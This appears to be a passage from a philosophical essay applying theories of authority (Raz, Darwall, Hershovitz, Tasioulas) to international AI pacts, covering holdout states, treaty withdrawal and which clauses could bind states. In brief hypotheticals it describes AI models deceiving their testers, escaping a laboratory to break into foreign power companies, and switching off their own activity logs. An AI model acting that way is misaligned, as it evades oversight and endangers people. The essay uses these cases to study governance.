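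Follesdal bases part of custom's authority on a principle of non-manipulation, which forbids harming others by disappointing reasonable expectations that one has deliberately encouraged. Suppose a government never joins an AI pact but announces every year that its laboratories are observing the limit, hoping its rivals will do the same. Under this principle, it may owe them restraint, or at least a warning before it changes course. But a government that has always openly rejected the limit has encouraged no such expectations. Custom also exempts persistent objectors, so it is least likely to bind the most determined holdouts. In any case, states have no general practice of limiting AI training that could have become custom.

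### The holdout's best cases

A holdout might have a safer policy than the pact's. Suppose a country permits only narrow models for weather forecasting and medical research, sets its limit at a tenth of the pact's, and invites foreign inspectors to check. It already fulfills its duty not to endanger others, and it is hard to see how obeying the pact body would help it do so better. The MIRI draft would still deny it large numbers of AI chips. If members kept refusing to sell it chips after their inspectors had found nothing wrong, the refusal would look more like pressure to join than a safety measure. The country's case would be much weaker if the policy it called safer were to build superintelligence using a method that only its own scientists trusted.

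A state that refuses a pact might belong to a rival one. If the two pacts set the same limit on training runs and had equally good inspectors, each could serve its own members, and neither would have much claim to authority over the other's. They could accept each other's inspection results, as countries accept each other's driving licenses. But if the rival pact allowed runs ten times as large, members of the stricter pact might conclude that restraint was pointless and abandon it. Both groups would then have reason to agree on one limit, though that alone would not settle whose limit to adopt. They would need evidence about which runs were dangerous and a fair way to decide what the evidence left open.

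The holdout might also complain that the terms lock in the leaders' advantage. By 2025, companies had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to an estimate MIRI cites. The MIRI draft would let existing models stay in use but cap new training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, so a newcomer could use less than a tenth of the computation behind any of those 30. The United States and China would also control amendments. Short-notice inspections of suspected sites need the consensus of the Executive Council, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites, which other members could not do.

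Third World countries made a similar complaint about the NPT, which recognizes only five nuclear-weapon states. Graham reports in *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty* that they objected to its division of the world into nuclear haves and have-nots and asserted that it would expire in 1995. Its members instead extended it indefinitely that year, and it now has about 190 parties, although India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined. A treaty with unequal terms can therefore attract almost every state, but wide membership does not make those terms fair.

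For an AI pact, the complaint is strongest against terms that do nothing for safety. Letting some members block inspections of their own sites, for example, makes the pact less safe as well as less equal. The complaint is weaker against the limit on new training runs, because a holdout that ignores the limit endangers third countries without correcting any injustice to itself. Giving newcomers access to the existing models on fair terms would be a better remedy.

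### Leaving a pact

Helfer, in *Terminating Treaties*, compares writing an exit clause to talking about divorce before a wedding. If a treaty has no such clause, Article 56 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* lets a state leave only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the state must give at least twelve months' notice. Article 62 also allows exit after a fundamental change of circumstances, under strict conditions. Finke suggests that these conditions might be met if a state outside an AI pact gained a realistic chance of overtaking its members. But Article 62 covers only changes the parties did not foresee, and a pact with many clauses about non-members would suggest they had foreseen this one.

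The NPT allows a party to leave if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty have jeopardized its "supreme interests". It must give three months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council, and explain the events. North Korea gave notice in 1993 but suspended it a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the next day, arguing that it had only one day of notice left to serve.

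Finke says that the UN does not recognize North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate. After North Korea's nuclear test in 2006, the Security Council imposed sanctions in Resolution 1718. The MIRI drafters acknowledge that the sanctions did not stop the country's weapons program.

On September 17, 2026, the general conference of the International Atomic Energy Agency reaffirmed that North Korea cannot be a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT (The Korea Times, *N. Korea rejects IAEA resolution, vows to maintain nuclear force*, 2026). Kim Yo-jong, sister of North Korea's leader, accused the agency of double standards. Eleven days later, a North Korean vice foreign minister told the UN General Assembly that the country's nuclear status could never be reversed (The Korea Times, *Senior NK diplomat says nuclear status can never be reversed*, 2026). In November,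 China's ambassador in Seoul said that the treaty's authority must be upheld (Kim, *Chinese Embassy reiterates support for Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty regarding North Korea*, 2026).

The MIRI drafters cite Resolution 1718 as a precedent for acting against a state that has left a pact, but it is a weaker precedent than they need. The Security Council acted under the UN Charter, which North Korea had not left, so the sanctions did not depend on whether it still belonged to the NPT. The sanctions were also collective and did not authorize any single government to bomb a reactor.

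Proposals for AI pacts use the NPT's "extraordinary events" test for withdrawal but differ on the other terms of leaving. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is a short draft that gives states a plain right to leave. Finke recommends a short notice period because an outside rival might build a large data center in as little as four months, and members would need time to respond. The MIRI drafters worry more about what the leaving state might do.

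| Text | Notice | Main condition on the leaving state |
|---|---|---|
| NPT | 3 months | Explain the extraordinary events |
| Finke's recommendation | 4 months | Extraordinary circumstances |
| 2023 compute-cap draft | 6 months | Extraordinary events, in its own judgment |
| MIRI draft | 12 months | Also give up or disable large chip clusters and chip-making equipment |

If a state has a legal right to leave a treaty, other members cannot treat the departure itself as a breach. But the right doesn't make everything the state does afterward permissible, just as a factory that may leave its industry association may not then pour waste into the river. Article 43 of the Vienna Convention sets a similar legal rule, that a state leaving a treaty keeps any duty it would have had without the treaty.

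The state's other duties after withdrawal depend on why it had them. Its duty to keep its promise ends with the notice period, provided it has warned the members who relied on it. Its duty not to endanger other peoples continues. On Raz's theory, its duty to obey the pact body may also continue if the state would still do better by following the body than by relying on its own judgment, since that duty did not depend on membership. A state that left over a dispute about inspection fees might therefore be legally free to ignore a pause order but still wrong to do so.

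Leaving can also weaken the body's authority. If the state sends the inspectors home, they will soon know much less about its training runs. Their orders may then become a poor guide, but the state caused their ignorance and can hardly use it as an excuse for taking more risk. It should give other countries some equally good way to check what it is doing. If it left because an outside rival had started to race, it might also lose its reason to observe the old limit, but it would still have a duty to avoid a run that was too dangerous in itself.

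The MIRI draft's exit terms are easiest to justify when a state leaves in order to race. They would be much harder to justify if a state left because the technical body had become corrupt, since the draft would make that state surrender its chips under the same body's supervision. But a state that wanted to race could also accuse the body of corruption, and other governments might have only twelve months to find out whether the accusation was true.

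## Does better guidance give anyone a right to command a state?

A state outside a pact might admit that the pact's inspectors are honest and judge training runs better than its own scientists do, and still ask why that entitles them to give it orders. We would be wise to follow the advice of a sister who is good with money, but we don't think we wrong her if we ignore it. Several philosophers argue that Raz's theory overlooks this difference between having good reason to follow someone's guidance and owing them obedience.

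### Answering to someone

The moral philosopher Stephen Darwall thinks authority is a relationship in which one party may make demands and the other must answer for not meeting them. A review of his 2006 book *The Second-Person Standpoint* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a sergeant who orders a private to do push-ups. If the order is valid, a private who refuses has in some sense wronged the sergeant, whereas someone who skips a healthy exercise has only made a mistake.

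Darwall calls the reason created by such an order "second-personal" because one person addresses it to another. *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority* (Star and Delmas 2011) describes another of his examples, in which someone is standing on your foot. You can demand that they move, and so can bystanders, as members of a moral community that forbids such things. Neither you nor the bystanders need to know more than the offender to make this demand. Darwall holds that the standing to make demands can never follow from superior knowledge or good results alone.

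McBride (2011), in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, examines Darwall's main counterexample to Raz, which concerns Darwall's own pension and is much like Green's example of Carol, the investment adviser. Darwall has good reason to provide for his retirement, apart from anything he owes to others, and he would do this best by doing whatever a financial expert tells him. If he ignores her and buys a worse fund, he has been imprudent, but she has no right to his obedience. Another example is an alarm clock with a recorded voice that says, "You must get out of bed now!" You might do well to treat the recording as an order, but the clock has no authority over you. Darwall thinks the same would be true of a person you hired to stand by the bed and say it.

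In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011), Darwall argues that Raz offers reasons of the wrong kind. It can be useful to treat something as true when it isn't. Even if everyone would be happier in a society that protected a certain right, that would not show that people have the right. A government might do better by treating a pact body's orders as binding, but on his view this would not make them binding.

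Darwall does not discuss treaties, but his objection is weaker against a pause order than against the pension expert. He allows that Raz's test can give the right answer when the reasons behind a directive already make the subject accountable to someone. If Darwall ignores the expert and retires poor, he may harm only himself. But a government that hosts a dangerous training run is already accountable to the people abroad whom it might kill, and they can demand that it stop.

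But a right to demand safety does not include a right to decide what safety requires. Darwall would want to know how the endangered peoples' claims give this particular group of inspectors authority. If those peoples had appointed the inspectors to act for them, that might answer him. The question would be harder to answer if two governments had appointed the inspectors and only informed everyone else.

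### What Raz concedes

Darwall treats the normal justification thesis as a sufficient condition for authority, though he notes that Raz did not present it as one. Raz's reply, *On Respect, Authority & Neutrality* (2010), repeats that the thesis is neither sufficient nor necessary. A body must also meet other conditions, including the independence condition. But this reply does not answer the pension example, because Darwall stipulates that the value of choosing for himself does not outweigh the value of a good pension.

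In his main reply, Raz agrees that the expert has no practical authority. If she is an expert, Darwall should believe that the fund she names is the best one for him. Once he believes it, she no longer knows better than he does which fund to buy, so he would gain nothing by treating her opinion as an order. Raz concludes that his test is not met when the only reason to think an instruction correct is that it represents an expert's view of what is good to do. According to McBride, the instruction itself can close the knowledge gap that the expert's authority would have depended on. Raz contrasts instructions that only convey an expert's view with those that coordinate people or make a vague boundary definite.

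McBride also points out that Raz takes the expert's instruction to be conditional. The expert tells Darwall which pension fund to buy if he is going to invest in one. To tell him simply to buy it, she would need to know much more, such as whether he should spend the money on his roof instead.

This reply defeats the counterexample, but it weakens the part of Raz's theory that relies on expertise. Eboo, the doctor whose orders Andy was supposed to follow, now looks like an adviser whom Andy should believe. Drug regulators have a stronger claim to authority, because a ban also sets a common standard that patients, pharmacists and insurers can rely on.

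A pause order that only reported the inspectors' alarm would also be advice, even if it was worded as a command. A government that believed the report would know what the inspectors knew, and wrongly disbelieving it would be a mistake about evidence. But the order might also set a limit on acceptable risk. Scientists could agree that a model has a 1-in-2,000 chance of escaping human control and still disagree about whether that is too much. Someone has to set that limit, and testing the model can't determine what it should be. An order that set it could bind even a government that already accepted the inspectors' figure.

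Raz also thinks that he and Darwall are explaining different things. Darwall asks who may demand that people perform the duties they already have, whereas Raz asks how anyone can impose new ones. Raz denies that this power includes the standing to hold people accountable. The distinction is fair, but Raz also wrote in *The Morality of Freedom* that legitimate authorities "are owed a duty of obedience". If governments owe that duty to the pact body, then the body is among those they wrong by disobeying, and Raz needs to explain how its usefulness could make them owe it obedience.

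### Trust in the guide

Star and Delmas defend Raz against the counterexamples while still holding that expertise can give someone authority. They suspect that we hesitate to call the expert or the cooking teacher an authority because we rarely know what is best for another adult. They think it would not be strange to say that a teacher had authority over her student if she knew everything about what was best for him and he had good grounds for believing that she did.

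Star and Delmas also compare a life coach you have hired with a stranger who has secretly gathered equally accurate information about you. Many people would say that only the coach could have authority. Darwall could explain this by pointing to your contract with the coach. Star and Delmas instead suggest that you have good grounds for trusting the coach and none for trusting the stranger.

That may be enough for the stranger, but a similar case between states suggests that trust is only part of the difference. Suppose a foreign intelligence agency hacks into a country's AI laboratory and warns the government that a training run is dangerous. The government has no idea whether to believe the warning until the agency publishes a record of a hundred past warnings, nearly all correct. The government now has excellent grounds for trusting the agency and ought to take the warning very seriously,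 but few people would say that the agency has acquired a right to give it orders.

Star and Delmas propose a broader conception of authority than Raz's or Darwall's in the last part of their article, which Star wrote. On this minimalist conception, the problem of authority is how anyone can rightly be subject to directives from outside themselves, and a directive need not come from a person. If someone in front of you is in pain, that fact directs you to help. They are therefore willing to say that even an alarm clock could have authority.

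On their view, a test result showing that a model deceives its testers might have authority over a government before any inspector says anything. This is partly right, since the government must respond to the result. But its ministers already knew that they should respond to facts. They wanted to know whether an order from the inspectors would give them a further duty, and a conception on which the facts themselves are directives doesn't help them much with that.

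### An infallible guide

In *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me...*, the legal philosopher Kenneth Himma (2007) objects to Raz's reliance on superior judgment. He argues that the opinion of someone who knows better than you usually deserves great weight, but not to replace yours. Many patients with cancer or AIDS compare their doctor's advice with the latest research, because a general practitioner cannot keep up with every disease. They may follow the doctor nearly every time and still make the decision themselves. Himma's principle is that you should keep your autonomy if you can get the benefits of someone's guidance by weighing it yourself.

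Weighing the inspectors' judgment may lead a government to the same decisions as obeying it. If the inspectors are usually right when they disagree with the national scientists, a government that knows nothing else about the run and weighs the two opinions correctly will side with the inspectors every time.

Weighing gives better results only where the government can tell in advance that its own scientists are more reliable, and Raz already excludes such cases from the inspectors' authority. Himma's careful patient and Raz's obedient one may therefore behave much the same in practice. Himma also accepts that deferring completely can make sense when the difference in competence is large enough.

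His stronger argument applies however good the results are. If a guide were never wrong about what morality requires and always directed people to do it, you would have to do what she directed, but only because morality already required it. If she fell silent, you would have the same duties, though you might have more trouble finding out what they were. So even perfect guidance does not create a duty to do something because the guide said so. In his reply to Darwall, Raz seems to concede this for a guide who only reports what people ought to do anyway.

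The dispute is then about guides who change people's reasons rather than only report them. Himma agrees that a legislature does this when it chooses which side of the road people must use. But he thinks someone who drives on the wrong side does wrong by endangering other drivers, who will be following the rule, and that disobeying the legislature adds nothing to the wrong. Enoch's example of the passenger raised the same doubt about orders in an emergency.

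Himma also argues that a legitimate state must be entitled to enforce its laws, and that this requires a duty owed to the state. If a 16-year-old steals from a stranger, the parents may punish the child but the stranger normally may not, even though the stranger is the victim. Himma says this is because the child owes the parents a duty to obey. Better judgment does not create such a duty, since a wiser neighbor may not punish the child either. This argument is less damaging to Raz because he treats the use of force as a separate question. A pact body might also have no means of punishing anyone.

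An authority may also have a right to command even if obedience is owed to others. A soccer player who handles the ball and plays on after the whistle mainly wrongs the other team, but the referee still had the right to stop play. Similarly, a government that ignored a sound pause order would mainly wrong the peoples it endangered and the members that had stopped their own runs. The technical body would have the right to decide what the government owed them, even if the government owed the body very little. This departs from Raz's claim that authorities are owed obedience, but it keeps their right to impose duties.

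### Being qualified and having the job

Critics argue that Raz confuses being qualified for authority with having it. For example, a spectator may judge fouls better than the referee, but the players should not stop when she shouts.

Raz's theory has an answer for political authorities, because a body can coordinate people only if they follow it. If half the players followed the spectator and half followed the referee, they couldn't play the game, so none of them would do better by following the spectator. Similarly, a university institute might have better inspectors than a pact and still lack authority over any training run, because no government would expect the others to stop training when the institute told them to.

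This answer doesn't deal with someone who gains recognition the wrong way. Suppose the spectator takes the whistle from the referee by force, and the frightened players obey her. She judges fouls better than he did, and the game goes on. Or suppose one powerful country's AI agency starts sending sensible pause orders to laboratories around the world, and governments follow them because they fear sanctions. The agency is now both a good judge and a de facto authority, so Raz's answer doesn't show that it lacks the right to command.

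In *The Role of Authority* (2011), Hershovitz denies that authority has a characteristic function, and argues that even if it had one, being able to perform it would not be enough to give someone authority. He thinks we should instead look at the roles people occupy, such as chef, teacher and parent, and ask whether the practices that contain these roles are justified. A neighbor who is better than you at getting children to sleep still doesn't get to set your child's bedtime, because she is not the parent.

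For a pact, this means asking whether the practice of international inspection is justified, including how it fills its posts and to whom the inspectors answer. The powerful country's agency does badly by this test, since no other country helped choose it. A state's consent can help put a body into its role, as it did with the arbitrator whom two neighbors picked from twenty equally good candidates. But holding a role is not enough either, because some practices are indefensible, such as slavery, in which a plantation overseer had a well-defined role but no right to anyone's obedience.

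Someone who follows Raz can accept much of this by saying that a practice of inspection is justified if it helps states act on their reasons. The inspectors' skill would then be part of the case for the practice, alongside the way states appointed them. That seems more plausible than saying that each inspector's right to command varies with their skill.

### What a people may decide badly

Tucker (2012), in *The Limits of Razian Authority*, considers two versions of the complaint that Raz's theory justifies too much. One, which he attributes to Himma, is that the theory puts no substantive limits on what an authority may do. Tucker thinks this fails because Raz does limit an authority's jurisdiction in this way, though "reluctantly and equivocally". The independence condition is probably the limit that matters most to states. A government could admit that a pact body has better judgment on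 a matter and still claim that its own people are entitled to decide it for themselves.

Individuals may choose their own careers and friends even if a government would choose better. To extend this to peoples, we need to know why making a choice oneself can matter more than making it well.

Sometimes a decision is valuable partly because people make it themselves. Foreign scholars might write a better constitution than a country's own assembly would, or a better history curriculum for its schools. But the people would lose their say in what kind of country they live in, and a better text would not fully make up for that. Much less is lost if foreign engineers calculate how high a dam should be.

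It also matters who is harmed by mistakes and whether anyone can correct them. If a country abolishes school exams and regrets it ten years later, most of the harm will have fallen on its own pupils, and its own voters may bring the exams back.

Many decisions about AI belong to a people on both grounds, such as whether judges may use chatbots to draft rulings, or how to support workers whose jobs disappear. If a country banned AI tutors for silly reasons, a treaty body should leave the ban alone, even if its experts could prove the tutors worked.

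A training run that might cause a global catastrophe is very different. A government gains little by working out for itself whether a model is dangerous. A mistake would mostly harm people in other countries, and no later government could reverse it. The independence condition also protects a people's interest in deciding for itself, and every other people has the same interest. A government that risks human extinction risks every country's ability to keep governing itself, so respect for self-government counts against the run at least as much as for it.

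Sovereignty need not give way whenever a decision affects foreigners, because nearly every important decision does. A run with a one-in-a-billion chance of killing a million people abroad has an expected toll of a thousandth of a life, which is surely less than that of a country's car exports. It could reasonably remain the country's own affair. Governments will disagree about which runs are that safe, and a government's own confidence cannot settle the matter, because governments would then have more sovereignty the more careless they were. For Raz, the condition depends on how much it really matters to get the decision right, given the evidence people could obtain.

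The hardest cases are training runs that bear on self-government. A former colony might be training a large model in its own languages so that its schools and courts need not depend on foreign companies. This is a much better reason than national prestige, and a pact body that ignored it would be neglecting one of the country's real interests. But it supports giving the country computing power and letting it choose what to train within safe limits, and does not support letting it put its neighbors, who may also be former colonies, in danger by finishing an unsafe run.

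### Good decisions reached the wrong way

Tucker takes Hershovitz's version of the complaint more seriously. Hershovitz objects that Raz's theory cannot explain why a rational and expert dictator would be illegitimate. Tucker thinks the objection has force but should target Raz's limits on jurisdiction rather than the normal justification thesis.

Hershovitz argues that the thesis makes an authority's legitimacy depend only on what it directs, not on how it decides. That is reasonable for some authorities. If your guitar lessons are going well, you don't care whether your teacher studied theories of music education or learned by experience. But we object when a government makes important decisions behind closed doors, even if the decisions are good.

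He gives several reasons for caring about procedure. Laws shape people's lives, so those who have no part in making them have less control over how they live. It is harder to identify experts on moral and political questions than on medicine, so nobody has a special claim to decide such questions for everyone else. A society can also distribute power unfairly, and people without it may become resigned or alienated.

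Hershovitz also thinks Raz's framing misses something about democracy. Raz asks what could justify holding some people duty-bound to obey others, but an ideal democracy has no separate group of rulers. Its citizens bind themselves, as a football team does when it decides which tournament to enter. Hershovitz admits that a problem remains, because the losers of a vote may not feel that they have bound themselves to anything.

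If Hershovitz is right, a government can pass Raz's test and still be illegitimate because its people have no voice, and a democratic government can be legitimate even if its people would do better without it. He writes that "making decisions together can be more important than getting them right." He accepts limits to this, because a fair procedure that kept producing disasters might undermine the values that made it worth having. His disagreement with Raz is partly one of degree. Raz agrees that participation has value in itself and can justify accepting somewhat worse decisions, but he thinks democracy's legitimacy depends on its ability to produce sound ones.

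When a mistake could be catastrophic, it is hard to accept that a fair procedure could make up for bad judgment. If a council that gave every country an equal vote kept clearing dangerous models, its fairness would be little comfort to the victims, and a bad enough mistake would leave nobody alive to vote. The other half of the argument is a greater threat to a pact, since it implies that excellent inspectors might lack authority because of how states set them up.

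Christiano and the philosopher Daniel Viehoff have replied, on behalf of Raz's theory, that fair procedure can be among the reasons an authority serves. People who must settle something together have reason to treat each other as equals. They act on that reason when they accept the result of a fair vote, whereas someone who ignores the result puts their own opinion above everybody else's. So a citizen might conform better to their reasons overall by obeying a law that the majority got slightly wrong.

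Hershovitz had considered this move and rejected it because he thinks it would make the thesis empty. If any good reason to obey someone can count, every correct theory of legitimacy is a version of Raz's. If kings ruled by divine right, for example, their subjects would have a reason to obey them, and would conform to it by obeying. He adds that Raz treated the choice of a career as an exception to the thesis. On the broader reading, Raz would have needed no exception, since people whose government chose their careers would be failing to act on their reason to choose for themselves.

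Hershovitz also argues that the test concerns the directive's subject matter. A rule about prescription drugs passes if it leads people to better decisions about drugs, and whether they reached those decisions in the right way is a separate question. This is persuasive for drugs, and for judging whether a model is trying to deceive its testers. It is less persuasive when states are dividing the burdens of a pact, because treating each other fairly is then a large part of the subject matter.

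### A pact written by two powers

Suppose the United States and China write a pact, keep every seat on its council, and tell every other country to obey or lose its supply of AI chips. Suppose also that the pact's inspectors are the best in the world. The MIRI draft would also start with a council of those two countries, but it is meant for countries that choose to join.

Read narrowly, Raz's test compares following the inspectors with relying on one's own judgment, and most countries would do better by following the inspectors. The inspectors would pass this test even if the two powers could just as easily have set up a fair council with the same inspectors. This is a serious weakness, because the other countries' complaint is that they were not given such a council.

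Hershovitz was writing about democracies and their citizens, but his argument supports that complaint. Unlike citizens who lose a vote, the other countries had no vote at all. The United States and China made the decision and left them to bear the burdens. The two countries have only about a fifth of the world's population, and China's citizens cannot vote their government out.

Christiano and Viehoff's reply would support some orders but not others. Suppose the council limits the world's training runs to 100 units of computation a year, gives each of the two powers 45 and leaves 10 for everyone else. The inspectors' expertise may support the total, but not the division. Countries normally have a reason to accept a common decision because doing so treats each other as equals, but that reason does not support a division that ranks most of them below two others.

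Suppose the inspectors find that a run in one of the excluded countries is dangerous and order a pause. The country has the same complaint about the council, but finishing the run would not win it a seat and would endanger people in other excluded countries. Its reasons still favor obeying, and it can obey while pressing its complaint against the two powers. So once fairness counts as one of the reasons served, the theory allows different verdicts on the division and the pause, whereas a rule that every unfair body lacks all authority would not.

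Unequal control also affects how well a body judges. Suppose that over five years the inspectors pause 12 of 40 runs in the excluded countries and 2 of 60 in the United States and China. The two powers' laboratories may be more careful, or their governments may have pressured the inspectors. An excluded country that cannot see the test results cannot tell which. The knowability condition then counts against the body's authority even if the inspectors were honest. Hershovitz likewise allows that a procedure can be evidence of how good its decisions are, for instance when it reduces bias.

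The reply rescues Raz's theory without making it trivial if it counts only reasons that we can state and defend without mentioning the authority they are supposed to support. One such reason is that peoples who share a danger should have a fair say in how to divide the burdens. The claims that subjects should obey their king and that other states should obey the United States and China do not qualify. But this restriction amends Raz's theory, because he thought that a duty to obey whoever won a lottery would be enough for the winner to pass his test.

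The rescue also changes what the theory explains. The division of computing power lacked authority because it was unfair, regardless of the inspectors' skill. Tucker's diagnosis suggests a tidier arrangement, in which the normal justification thesis remains a test of guidance and fairness is a separate limit on an authority's jurisdiction, like the independence condition. This limit would have to allow for degrees, or it would also excuse a country that ignored the pause order. On either arrangement, better guidance can be a large part, but not all, of the case for a right to command states.

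Counting fairness as a reason does not settle what a fair council would look like. Reasonable governments could argue about that for years, though none of them would give two countries every seat. If every state had one vote, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would count for as much as India, with 1.4 billion. If votes followed population, India and China together would hold more than a third of them. The Montreal Protocol's double majority is one compromise, and there are surely others.

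## Which parts of an AI pact would have authority, and over whom?

Under Raz's normal justification thesis, a pact body's authority depends on whether a particular subject would do better on a particular matter by obeying it. The body might therefore have authority over training runs but not chip prices, or bind one state on a question where it does not bind another. A country with no seat on the pact's council, for example, might rightly reject the share of the world's computing power that the council assigns it and still have a duty to obey the council's pause order. In law, by contrast, a treaty in force binds its parties to all of its terms.

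Scherz calls variation in authority between matters "domain fragmentation" and variation between subjects "subject fragmentation". Krehoff thinks we can compare a state's authority with an international institution's only if we divide both by domain, and that a conflict in one domain need not spread to the others. A government could therefore refuse to let a pact body rewrite its school curriculum and still accept the body's inspectors. Five possible clauses show how much a pact's authority can vary.

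### Reporting incidents

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a laboratory's computers and starts breaking into power companies abroad. Neighboring countries that hear about it within hours can disconnect their networks, and are less likely to mistake the break-ins for an attack by the laboratory's home government. That government has a strong reason to warn them, but it may be tempted to wait until it knows more, or until after an election.

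A government knows more than outsiders about what happened in its own laboratory, but less about what other countries need to know. If a model switches off its own activity logs in three countries, each government may see a local glitch, while a body that receives all three reports can see that they describe the same fault. So a body that decides which events states must report, and how soon, can improve on each state's own judgment.

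Self-government is only a weak objection to such a rule, because a country that gives a warning can still run its own affairs, and the warning need not include the model's code. States can also check fairly easily whether the system works by comparing the warnings they received with what later became known.

A communication channel alone, like the one the United States and China have planned, gives nobody this authority. The earlier MIRI text from If Anyone Builds It requires a party that discovers a training run above the limit to report it, halt it, and wait for the pact's agency to approve before resuming. A government that ratified this text would owe the report because it had promised to make one, but the agency would need authority to decide when the run could resume.

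### A compute limit

A state that sets its own limit can avoid endangering other peoples but cannot restrain its rivals. A pact body can help states do both if the leading AI powers follow it.

It is harder to know whether the body has chosen the right number. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, nobody knows how much training computation would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, so the paper recommends a low limit. Suppose the evidence would support any limit between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP. Within that range, having a common limit may matter more than having the best one, so the body's choice could bind a government that would have chosen differently. A limit of 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is outside the range, would make nobody safer and would stop a student from training a small translation model.

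Self-government matters somewhat here, because expertise does not settle how much growth to give up for safety. That is a good reason to let members vote on the limit, but not to let each member set its own, because the others would then lose the protection the limit was meant to provide.

### Inspections

A government usually knows more than any inspector about what its own data centers are doing, so inspectors would often fail Raz's test if it were only about knowledge. But the government also has reason to reassure other countries, and it can do this by letting outsiders inspect its data centers, because its word alone is not enough even when it is telling the truth.

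The inspectors' authority would have to cover practical matters, such as which sites they visit and when. The earlier MIRI text suggests they should be able to get from an airport with scheduled international flights to any large chip cluster within twelve hours. It also lets the agency tell a country to move its chips into fewer places. A government might easily keep track of its own sixty sites, but it would not know how many sites an agency with forty inspectors could watch.

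A data center may also hold tax files or hospital records, which a country has good reason to protect under its own laws. Inspectors can check what the chips are doing without copying these records, so the purpose of inspection doesn't justify an order to hand them over. Military sites are a harder case, because even the number of chips may be secret.

A state can see how inspectors behave on its own territory but not whether they are equally strict elsewhere. It could find out more if its nationals joined inspection teams abroad.

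### Human control of military decisions

Suppose a pact turned the spoken understanding between Trump and Xi into a clause requiring human control of military decisions, and gave a body the power to interpret it. States already have a duty not to let a software fault start a war, so the body could add little to that duty, but it could define human control. An officer who has 20 seconds to approve 40 targets gets half a second for each, and arguably controls very little. Governments may disagree about whether that counts as human control, and each will prefer a definition that its own weapons meet.

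Self-government matters more for rules about human approval of weapons use than for rules about incident reports. A warship's crew may have eight seconds to stop an incoming missile, and a rule requiring human approval of every shot could sink the ship. It seems mostly up to the country whether its own sailors run that risk. A nuclear launch is different, because a mistake could kill millions of people abroad.

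The main obstacle to authority is that states could not tell whether the rule was working. Inspectors can count chips, but to learn whether an officer or a program chose a target, they would have to study a country's command systems. Few armed forces would allow that, and any that did could change the software an hour after the inspectors left. A treaty body might have some authority over launch procedures that nuclear powers were willing to disclose, but it would have hardly any over missile defenses that nobody could check. States would still have the duty to avoid an accidental war.

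### Shared values for AI systems

A clause might require all AI systems to promote social harmony and individual freedom. Governments that signed it could mean very different things by those terms, so the pact body would have to decide how a chatbot should answer questions about assisted dying or a banned opposition party.

Krehoff distinguishes the choice of overall goals from the technical work of achieving them. Authority over technical work is fairly easy to justify, because some people know more about it than others. Authority over overall goals would require moral experts whom the rest of us could identify. Krehoff concludes that people are normally free to choose goals for themselves, unless something has severely impaired their ability to reason morally and take part in democratic decisions. He presents this as a modification of Raz's theory, which he thinks gives subjects too small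 a role.

Raz's own conditions give much the same result for most of this clause. There is no good evidence that a pact body would make better judgments about assisted dying than a country's own people, who have a strong claim to decide the question themselves. Even if it did, governments would have great difficulty finding that out.

But some of the "values" in such a clause might be safety rules. An AI system should not deceive its testers or help someone make a pathogen. These rules protect people in every country, and testers can measure how often a model breaks them. A body could have authority over these rules without having any over what chatbots say about marriage. Krehoff's two levels overlap even here. A model that refuses every question about viruses denies help to doctors as well as terrorists, and deciding how much usefulness to give up for safety is partly a choice of goals.

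Krehoff also suggests that an international institution's legitimacy may depend on how well it protects self-determination, especially for the citizens of weaker states. A pact could protect it by letting each country adjust imported AI models within the safety rules. A small country whose schools depend on a foreign company's model would gain more from being able to adjust the model than from a list of shared values.

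Raz did not assess any of these clauses. The table applies his conditions to them, assuming that the body is competent and that the leading AI powers follow it.

| Clause | Reason served | Better than the state's own judgment? | Does self-government outweigh the gain? | Can states find out? | Likely authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Warning others in time | Yes, on what to report and when | No | Yes | Strong |
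| Compute limit set by the body | Avoiding danger and a race | Yes, within a plausible range | No, if members have a say | Partly | Strong within the range |
| Inspections | Reassuring other states | Yes, because others need more than the state's word | No for chips, yes for unrelated files | Mostly | Strong over access to chips |
| Human control of military decisions | Preventing accidental war | Perhaps, on definitions | Sometimes | Rarely | Weak, except perhaps over nuclear launches |
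| Shared values for AI systems | Disputed, apart from safety | No, apart from safety rules | Yes, apart from safety rules | No, apart from safety rules | None, apart from safety rules |

### Is the most expert state bound less?

On Raz's theory, an expert pharmacologist may be free of a drug law that binds everyone else. The country with the best AI researchers might argue that it is similarly free of an AI pact, and the United States and China could each claim to be that country.

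In Quigley's (2023) version of the example, in *Against Deference to Authority*, the pharmacologist is deciding whether to take an illegal drug for a rare health condition, and the risk is mostly her own. A government that clears a dangerous training run puts other people at risk and may be under pressure to clear it, so it is more like a pharmacologist who wants to sell a drug that only she has tested.

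Suppose a government's scientists judge 90% of ordinary runs correctly, but only 60% of the runs that ministers badly want to finish. If ministers badly want 20 runs out of 100, the scientists get 84 right. Inspectors who are right 85% of the time on both kinds get 85. But the government would get 89 right if it obeyed the inspectors on those 20 runs and trusted its own scientists on the other 80. If the government could know this, then as far as accuracy is concerned, the inspectors would have authority over only those 20 runs, which are the ones the government least wanted to submit to them.

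American exceptionalism, as Scherz describes it, is the idea that the United States is exempt from public international law. Tasioulas allows authority to vary from state to state, so he cannot reject the idea just because it treats states unequally. He argues instead that every state has reasons to promote other peoples' self-determination, and that these reasons require "a network of international legal norms that is universally binding". Since the United States has these reasons too, they support a system that also binds it.

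This is a good argument against a general exemption but a weaker one against a narrow exemption, because the network could survive if one expert country were exempt from a single rule about testing medical models. The argument therefore has to be made separately for each rule.

It succeeds for a compute limit. Suppose the United States ignores the limit whenever its own scientists judge a run safe, and does ten large runs in a year. All ten may be safe, but China can see only the power use and the chips. In the earlier example of two states, restraint made sense for each only if it thought the other was more than 50% likely to do the same. If China's estimate of the chance that the United States will show restraint falls from 80% to 40%, China has reason to race.

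So the United States should compare a limit that China also observes with relying on American scientists while China races, not just ask who judges American training runs better. The same applies to China if it claims the exemption. Quigley makes the general point that the benefits of coordination, unlike those of expert guidance, do not vary from subject to subject.

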